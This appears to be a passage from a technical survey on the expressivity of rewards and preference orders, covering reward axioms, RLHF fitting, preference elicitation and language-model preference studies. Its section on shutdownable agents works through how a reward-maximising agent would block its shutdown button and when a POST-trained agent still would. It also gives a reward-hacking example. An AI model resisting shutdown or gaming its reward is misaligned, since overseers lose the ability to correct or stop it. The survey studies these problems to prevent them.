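For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare those policies with the unacceptable ones that differ from one of them in a single state. One can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. A series of such changes to an unacceptable policy must reach one of these neighbouring policies before it reaches the acceptable set, so if the acceptable policies have higher returns than the neighbours, they also have higher returns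 than all the other unacceptable policies.

The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task. But the task can be very long, because an environment with 20 states and four actions has about 1.1 × 10¹² policies to put in order. Abel and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards may take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1.

A designer who is unsure about the environment may also find that no single reward function works for every possibility. Suppose there are two rooms, and the acceptable policies press the red button in the first room and the blue one in the second. If red means "stay" and blue means "switch rooms", the agent ends up staying in the first room. If the buttons work the other way round, it ends up staying in the second. A reward function that depends only on the room would have to favour the first room in one case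 and the second room in the other, so none works for both.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these shares don't show how often a designer would have a task that rewards can't express.

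In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. The agent quickly learned one of them from rewards computed from the two policies, but learned slightly different behaviour from the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The computed rewards thus conveyed the task, but the designer had to know the right policies beforehand.

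### Five axioms for Markov reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences this is true of. They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and they require five axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, say that the preferences form a weak order. The other three are:

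- Independence of lotteries: A ≽ B exactly when a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for sets.)
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: let t·A be the lottery A with the step t added at the beginning. Each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B and with p = 1/(1 + γ(t)),

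p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which hold exactly when some utility function u on histories ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. Written in terms of u, the fifth axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

In other words, adding the same step to the start of both lotteries multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of the step t alone, this gives

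u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

This is a discounted sum like the one that follows from Koopmans's axioms, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A discount of 0 means that nothing after the step matters, as when a game ends. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function of this kind exists exactly when all five axioms hold.

The two meals violate the fifth axiom. After a fish lunch, meat is the better dinner, and after a meat lunch, fish is. Because γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can shrink or remove a difference but cannot reverse it. Meat would therefore have to be both better and worse than fish as a dinner on its own.

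Without the fifth axiom, one can still define the reward for each step as the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it can require remembering the entire history.

#### Constraints and risk

Some common goals violate the earlier axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on the expected value of some quantity conflicts with both independence and continuity. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most one parcel on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and breaks nothing, and plan B makes 10 but breaks two parcels, so A is better. Now suppose that, under either plan, the robot stays in its garage with probability ½. Plan B then averages 5 deliveries and one broken parcel, which is allowed, while plan A averages only 2.5 deliveries, so B is now better.

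Aversion to risk can make the best action depend on the past. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1, and its score is the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute such cases to the fifth axiom, and say remembering the first number solves the problem. But the score also violates independence, and remembering the first number doesn't fix that. A certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0, yet an even chance of 1 or 0 scores −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0.

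### Richer objectives

Continuity fails if someone regards an outcome as so bad that no benefit could justify any added risk of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that without continuity, each utility becomes a list of numbers, compared lexicographically.

They add an axiom called Safety First, which requires any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome to be worse than every lottery with none. Lotteries can then be ranked first by the probability of staying safe and then by the expected utility given safety. A plan with a 99.9% chance of safety beats one with a 99.8% chance, however much more useful the second plan is.

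Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, under such lexicographic objectives as under ordinary rewards, some policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise is optimal from every starting state. With a limit on an expected cost, the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent starts. Their proof assumes that every component of the reward has a discount below 1, but their safety model doesn't discount the probability of staying safe, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that model.

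A strict priority for safety is also impractical, because almost every useful action carries some risk. An agent that could lower its risk by one in a billion by doing nothing would do nothing. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that cases without a trade-off may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty for the unsafe outcome ranks deterministic policies in the same order as the strict priority does, as long as their safety doesn't depend on infinitely small differences.

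Other extensions can express the household's wish for two different meals:

- *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of policies that don't randomise. One reward could count the fish meals and another the meat meals, with at least one of each required.
- *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers applying a function to a policy's expected total. If each fish meal earns 1, without discounting, the varied policies total 1 and the others total 0 or 2, so a function that is highest at 1 picks out the varied ones.

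The second of these papers also shows that, for some pairs of formalisms, each can express preferences that the other cannot. Linear temporal logic can express a preference for visiting a place at least once, which a long-run average reward cannot, because a single visit doesn't change the average. But linear temporal logic cannot express some orders on policies that Markov rewards and average rewards can.

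*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps a single reward but replaces the discounted sum. Dynamic programming needs only a rule that computes the score of a trajectory from its first reward and the score of the rest. For example, the lowest reward in a trajectory is the smaller of its first reward and the lowest reward in the rest. In the paper's experiments, changing the rule led agents to prefer different policies.

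Abel and Ho suggest treating all these notations as languages, in which rewards are the words and preferences are their meanings. Two reward functions can then have the same meaning. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might also reward herself for every improvement in her daily time. If she subtracts as much for getting slower, the extra rewards cancel out and the best training plan stays the same. If she subtracts less, she can collect rewards forever by alternating between slow and fast days.

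In Abel and Ho's list of goal languages, average rewards, limits on costs, lexicographic goals and temporal logic can all express more than Markov reward. Markov reward makes planning easy, while they note that average rewards are harder to compute with than discounted ones. They list the effect on planning as unknown for goals that require only a good enough result. They also point out that combining goals is different from combining behaviour. If a rat knows the best route to a large cheese and a blue one, and the best route to the large cheese and a pink one, it cannot find the best route to all three by averaging those two routes.

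### Adding memory to the state

A common reply to these limits is that the designer chose the wrong states. If we split "dinner" into "dinner after fish" and "dinner after meat", a Markov reward can give 1 for choosing meat in the first state or fish in the second, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies then have a return of γ, and the other two have 0.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that this works in general for rewards computed by a monitor, a device similar to a reward machine. A policy that knows only the combined state of the environment and the monitor can be optimal. Abel and colleagues' theorem therefore limits rewards for a given description of the states, and a designer who can change the description can often avoid that limit.

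Adding memory to the state increases the number of states, as it does with reward machines. In the extreme case, each state contains the whole history. With four moves at each of ten steps and no chance events, there are 1,398,101 histories of up to ten steps. The agent never returns to an earlier state, so it cannot directly reuse what it learned there. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study Markov rewards. Memory is worth adding when a small amount is enough, as with the meals. It does not help with goals that violate independence or continuity, because no utility function on histories can represent them.

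### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Even when suitable rewards exist, people may not be able to write them down. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of traffic control with a reward for high average speed, which vehicles can raise by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead say which of two trajectories they prefer, over many pairs, and a program fits rewards to their answers.

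The standard method assumes that people usually choose the trajectory with the higher return but sometimes make mistakes. If the returns are R₁ and R₂, the probability of choosing the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The program looks for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

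If the two trajectories in each comparison always have the same length, the comparisons can't show whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step. Adding 1 per step raises both returns equally, so it changes none of the probabilities. But if an agent can decide when to finish, the added reward encourages it to delay the end.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward function written by a person and learn only a correction to it. They repeatedly train an agent on the current rewards, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a safe but imperfect policy, and adjust the rewards to fit these preferences. When the written rewards favour the wrong trajectory, the method tends to lower the rewards for the bad trajectory instead of raising those for the good one, on the assumption that the usual mistake is to reward something too highly. In tests on problems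 known for misleading rewards, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. A program generated the preferences using the probability formula above, so the tests do not show how well the method works with people who judge trajectories differently.

#### Summed reward or regret

People may not judge a short clip by the rewards in it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a charger four steps away. In one clip it takes three steps towards the charger, and in another, three steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −3, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

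*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which people judge regret, or how much worse each action is than the best one available. Each step towards the charger has a regret of 0, while each step away has a regret of 2 because it uses up one step and adds another to the way back. The total regrets are 0 and 6, which gives a probability of 99.8% for the first clip.

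The difference matters because the fitting program has to assume one model or the other. If people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward, it will assign reward to steps towards the charger as well as to reaching it. The robot may behave correctly at first, but if someone moves the charger, it will still earn rewards for walking to the old place.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as judging a clip by the sum of its rewards and the value they expect from its final state. For the two clips, this gives −3 − 1 = −4 and −3 − 7 = −10, which again differ by 6. When nothing happens by chance and there is no discounting, this sum differs from regret only by the value of the starting state, so the two models agree whenever both clips start in the same place. Separating the rewards from the expected value also helps to distinguish what people want from what they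 believe. For example, someone may dislike a clip that ends in front of a door only because they wrongly think the door is locked.

People's preferences may also depend on their beliefs about the agent's abilities. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a person who prefers it may be training a car that will drive off the edge. They propose a model in which people judge each action by how well they expect the agent to do afterwards. In their study, information that changed participants' expectations also changed the preferences they gave. In simulations, assuming that the agent would act perfectly often led to worse results than taking a realistic view of its abilities.

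### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

An agent that ranks every trajectory by its return will often rank a later shutdown above an earlier one, because it can collect more reward in the extra time. This gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to remove this reason by training agents to satisfy POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

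This order has to leave some pairs of trajectories uncompared. If "no preference" meant indifference, transitivity would rule out any preference between two long trajectories, since the agent would be indifferent between each of them and the same short one. Thornley first made the proposal in *The Shutdown Problem*, which starts from a theorem about when agents will interfere with a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about tampering in itself. Agents that meet the assumptions act on their preferences between these results, and many would expect to achieve more by staying switched on. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theorem and similar ones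 all assume complete preferences, which POST gives up.

#### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

Real actions rarely determine exactly when shutdown happens, but they can change how likely it is at a given time. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. If two options give positive probability to the same finite set of trajectory lengths, the agent calculates each option's expected utility conditional on each length, adds these up without weighting them by the probability of each length, and chooses the option with the higher sum.

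Suppose that an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some effort on blocking it:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Expected utility | Sum for Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 90% | 5 | 20 | 6.5 | 25 |
| Block the button | 10% | 4 | 19 | 17.5 | 23 |

An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the button, but one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone, because the effort of blocking it lowers the agent's utility for both trajectory lengths and the agent gives no weight to the higher chance of a late shutdown. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if certain that they could not affect their chance of dying at any moment.

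#### Training with varied lengths

To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues use a reward function called DReST. The agent goes through the same situation many times and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of having more time.

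With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short one in both of the first two rounds gets 0.9 times c/m for choosing it again, but 1.11 times c/m for choosing the long one. Like the household that wants different meals, this reward depends on the past. But the agent can neither see nor remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proves that the agent does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as possible. The paper also reports the first tests of the method, on simple agents that each learned a single small grid.

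Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained agents on 976 small grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a language model on written descriptions of similar choices with five possible answers. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the trajectory length it chooses. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

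| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent trained with the PPO algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent trained with the A2C algorithm | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The grid agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, so these agents were still far from choosing evenly. Their only way to avoid shutdown was to step on a button. The tests therefore support the claim that training can produce POST-like choices, but not yet the claim that capable agents with these preferences would accept shutdown.

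#### Objections and replies

A perfectly neutral agent on these grids presses the delay button half the time, which is an obvious worry. Thornley answers that the agent chooses the trajectory length directly on a grid, whereas nearly every option in the world leaves some chance of each length. Neutrality+ therefore applies in the world, and the agent will not give anything up to change those chances.

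But the protection depends on resistance lowering the agent's utilities. If blocking the button also freed the agent from interruptions and so raised its utilities to 6 and 21, the sum would be 27 and the agent would block the button. Neutrality+ also does not apply to an option that makes one of the lengths impossible. So designers would have to make sure that interfering with shutdown never helps the agent with its work.

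Ignoring probabilities can also make an agent less useful. Suppose that early shutdown is almost certain. An option with a utility of 0 for early shutdown and 26 for late shutdown still beats one with 5 and 20, because the sums are 26 and 25, although the agent will almost certainly achieve nothing. The designers can reduce this problem by choosing the scale of the utilities for each length, which works like a fixed weight. If they halve the utilities for late shutdown, the sums become 13 and 15, and the agent sensibly chooses the second option. However, the weights must not change when the agent changes its own chance of shutdown, or it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

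Incomplete preferences can also let an agent trade its way to a worse outcome. If it has no preference between a long trajectory and either of two short ones, it might swap the better short trajectory for the long one, then swap the long one for the worse short one, without either swap going against its preferences. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. That requires remembering past options, but the training method depends on the agent not remembering which lengths it chose in earlier rounds. The two requirements are compatible only if the agent can remember its options within a task but not between training rounds.

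## Learning an order over bundles from comparisons

A program can learn from comparisons of trajectories by finding the rewards that best explain the answers. When there are only a few bundles, a program can instead track every order that the answers still allow. Each answer of the form "this bundle over that one" rules out every order that ranks the two the other way. The orders that remain depend on which ones the program considered at the start.

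Suppose a program questions the person in the torch example, given only that adding any item improves a bundle and that there are no ties. With an additive utility function, 12 orders are possible. Including a term for each pair of items allows all 48 orders that meet these conditions.

| Question | Answer | Additive orders left | Orders left with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern or batteries? | lantern | 6 | 24 |
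| Batteries or torch? | batteries | 2 | 8 |
| Torch and batteries, or lantern? | torch and batteries | 1 | 6 |

After three answers, the additive program has one order left that agrees with all of them. But this order ranks the lantern above the torch, so it also ranks the batteries and lantern above the torch and batteries, although the person prefers the torch and batteries. It also wrongly ranks the torch and lantern above the torch and batteries. The program with pair terms makes no prediction about the three two-item bundles, because they could still come in any order.

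Agreement with past answers is therefore weak evidence that a model is right. Only a question whose answer the additive program already treats as certain could reveal the program's mistake. An example is asking the person to choose between the torch and batteries and the batteries and lantern. No additive order would fit that answer together with the earlier ones, but a program designed to ask as few questions as possible would never ask the question.

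### How many answers are needed

A set of comparisons determines an additive order if it is the only additive order consistent with all of them. Christian, Conder and Slinko, in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orders*, proved that determining an additive order on the bundles of n welcome items always takes at least n − 1 comparisons. This answered a question Fishburn, Pekeč and Reeds asked in *Subset Comparisons for Additive Linear Orders*.

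The proof is geometric. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, the weights that produce a given order fill an (n − 1)-dimensional region with flat sides. Such a region has at least n sides, just as a polygon has at least three. Each side corresponds to a comparison that the others do not imply, except that one side may come from the requirement that weights be positive, which is known without asking a question.

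All three of the person's answers about the torch are necessary. If the person had preferred the lantern to the torch and batteries together, that answer and a preference for the batteries over the torch would have been enough. With four items, 14 additive orders share the same ranking of the items. Two of them need three comparisons, nine need four and three need five. With six items, 180 of the 124,187 orders need only five comparisons, while 20 need thirteen.

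Fishburn and colleagues showed that the smallest set of comparisons that determines an order contains only pairs of bundles that are adjacent in that order. These comparisons are likely to be the hardest for a person to make, because the two bundles may be almost equally good.

A questioner also doesn't know in advance which comparisons will matter. Six comparisons can determine some orders over bundles of seven items, but there are about 1.08 × 10¹² possible additive orders, so finding the right one takes at least 40 yes-or-no answers in the worst case.

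#### Valuations without structure

If bidders can have any valuation, an auctioneer may need an enormous amount of information even to find the division of the items with the highest total value. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that with two bidders and an even number of items, this can take at least one bit for every set of exactly half the items. That is 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 17 gigabytes for 40. The argument runs as follows:

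- Consider valuations that give 1 to any set of more than half the items, 0 to any set of fewer than half, and either 0 or 1 to each set of exactly half. For each such valuation v, let its mirror image v* value a set at 1 minus what v gives to the remaining items.
- If one bidder has v and the other has v*, every division has a total value of 1.
- Suppose that the auctioneer's conversation with the bidders is the same for v and v* as for a different pair, u and u*. Each bidder responds only to their own valuation and what they have heard, so the conversation must also be the same for v with u*, and for u with v*. The auctioneer then chooses the same division in all four cases.
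- In one of the two mixed cases, some division is worth 2, so the auctioneer must choose one that is. But that division is worth 0 in the other mixed case, where giving one bidder everything would be worth 1.
- Each valuation v therefore needs a different conversation, and the number of these valuations is 2 to the power of the number of half-sized sets.

The bound applies to any kind of question, including questions in ordinary language.

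#### Learning a CP-net

Learning is much easier if preferences have a simple structure. Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini showed in 2010 that a program can learn an acyclic CP-net with yes-or-no attributes by asking questions whose number grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes, as long as the tables stay small. The user answers questions about swaps and, whenever the program proposes a complete CP-net, points out a swap that the CP-net gets wrong.

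The logarithm comes from repeated halving. Suppose a diner prefers white wine with one dinner and red with another, and the dinners differ in 1,000 other attributes. The program changes half of these attributes and asks about the wine again. The answer shows which half contains a change that reverses the preference, and the program splits that half the same way. About ten questions are enough to find an attribute that the choice of wine depends on.

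### Predicting only where simple models agree

A program can also choose which interaction terms to use based on the answers. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* that many models usually fit the same answers. These models can disagree about other bundles, just as additive orders with the same item ranking can.

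The choice of terms can also reverse a prediction. Suppose the only answer so far is that item 1 is better than item 2. If only item 1 has a weight, the weight must be positive, so having both items is better than having neither. If only item 2 has a weight, it must be negative, so having neither is better.

Their method, robust ordinal regression, keeps only the simplest sets of terms that fit all the answers. It first minimises the size of the largest group of interacting items, then the number of terms, then the total size of the groups. It predicts that one bundle beats another only if this holds for every remaining set of terms and every choice of weights that fits the answers. Finding the smallest possible size for the largest group takes polynomial time, but minimising the number of terms is NP-hard.

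This caution doesn't help if all the simplest models are wrong. After the three answers about the torch, they contain only single-item terms, so the method makes the same two mistakes as the additive program. It recovers if the person then says they prefer the torch and batteries to the batteries and lantern. The simplest models now have a term for the torch with batteries and weights for two of the single items. They all correctly rank the batteries and lantern above the torch and lantern. A program that allows every pair term would still need the person to compare those two bundles.

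Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from 50 users, with each film described by eight genres.

| Method | Pairs it made a prediction for | Predictions that were right | Pairs with different ratings that it ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ordinal regression | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% | 92% |
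| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% | 65% |

The third column counts any prediction about two equally rated films as wrong. Linear regression and the support vector machine ranked at least 90% of the other pairs correctly, so most of their errors came from ties. The method's caution helped here mainly because it predicted fewer preferences between films the user had rated equally.

In later work, Gilbert and colleagues fitted several models to 81,272 matches of the video game League of Legends. They used win rates, not anyone's preferences, to compare single characters and pairs of characters from opposing teams. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, an additive model scored 0.16 and a model with pair terms scored 0.80. A model with adjustments for one character facing another scored 0.94 with the same number of parameters as the pair model. These scores measure how well the models fit their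 training data, not how well they predict new matches.

### Language models as stand-ins

Some universities ask students about interactions between courses. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) describes Course Match, a system in which students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can adjust the value of any pair by −200 to 200. With 25 courses, there are 300 pairs to consider.

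A student may find it easier to write that two courses complement each other, or that two others cover similar topics, than to compare whole sets of courses. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses language models to turn such statements into preferences over sets of courses, which existing allocation methods can then use. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), a language model instead questions each bidder in an auction and bids on their behalf. The paper reports that this needed much less communication than an older program that asks structured questions, and that the allocations were still good.

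These savings are consistent with Nisan and Segal's bound. A language model can predict that a torch needs batteries before the bidder mentions it, so a bidder with ordinary tastes has less to explain, but one with unusual tastes must still explain them or the model will bid for the wrong things.

The auction tests simulated each bidder from a written description. Different language models gave consistent bundle values from the same description. This is evidence that the models interpret descriptions similarly, but not that a real bidder would agree with the values.

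The values may also depend on the form of the question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models descriptions of what someone wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models how much the person would pay for one option, and how much one option's price would have to change to make it as good as another. If a model answers that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second flight should need a $50 discount to be as good as the first.

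No single set of values fitted all the answers of any model. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different options. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so they could not tell which kind of question was more accurate, or whether people would be more consistent.

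Their tests covered single items, but such errors can be larger for interaction terms. The term for the torch and batteries depends on three values, so if each can be wrong by $10, the term can be wrong by $30.

### What language models themselves prefer

Researchers also use comparisons to study the preferences of language models themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then fitted a normal distribution of utilities to each outcome. If outcomes x and y have means μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the probability of choosing x is

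Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, this probability is 76%.

In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

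When the outcomes were amounts of a single good, the utility of N units was often close to a ln N + b, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. But the separate utilities of two different goods don't determine the utility of having both, as the torch and batteries show.

#### Wording, order and noise

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. This keeps a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference, but makes it look like indifference. A model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

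*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether inconsistent answers are just noise around a single order. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every outcome, a model that chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Every model tested violated this condition by more than such noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. But Mazeika and colleagues allow a different amount of noise for each outcome, which can also produce such violations, so this result alone does not rule out their model.

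A single ranking can still predict most choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. This accuracy depends only on which option a model chooses more often, so it can be high even if the predicted percentages are wrong. The paper also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how the models behave.

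Other recent tests change what the models compare. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies one quantity in an outcome and compares each version with a fixed alternative. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses a study by Ren and colleagues in which models compare two experiences from conversation transcripts. The study also estimates a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. We need a zero point to tell whether adding an outcome to a bundle would improve it, because comparisons between single outcomes show only which is better.

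#### Tests on bundles

A few tests do use bundles of goods. Suppose a shopper has £10 each week to spend on batteries and candles:

| Week | Price of batteries | Price of candles | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 batteries and 4 candles |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 batteries and 2 candles |

In each week, the other week's purchase would have cost only £8. If more is better, the first week's choice shows that the shopper prefers the first bundle, and the second week's choice shows the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains every choice. A common measure of how badly choices violate GARP is the factor by which one must shrink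 the budgets to remove the contradictions, which is 0.8 for this shopper.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using GARP to evaluate language models and to train them to choose more consistently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also has models choose between bundles, and tests whether their choices are transitive, whether they change gradually as a bundle improves, and whether adding a third option changes the odds between the first two.

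Satisfying GARP shows only that some utility function fits the choices, not that this function is additive or has few interaction terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that had applied GARP to models trained with newer methods that do not assume transitive preferences. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analysed data on 154 consumers, of whom only 20 satisfied GARP over all 50 periods.
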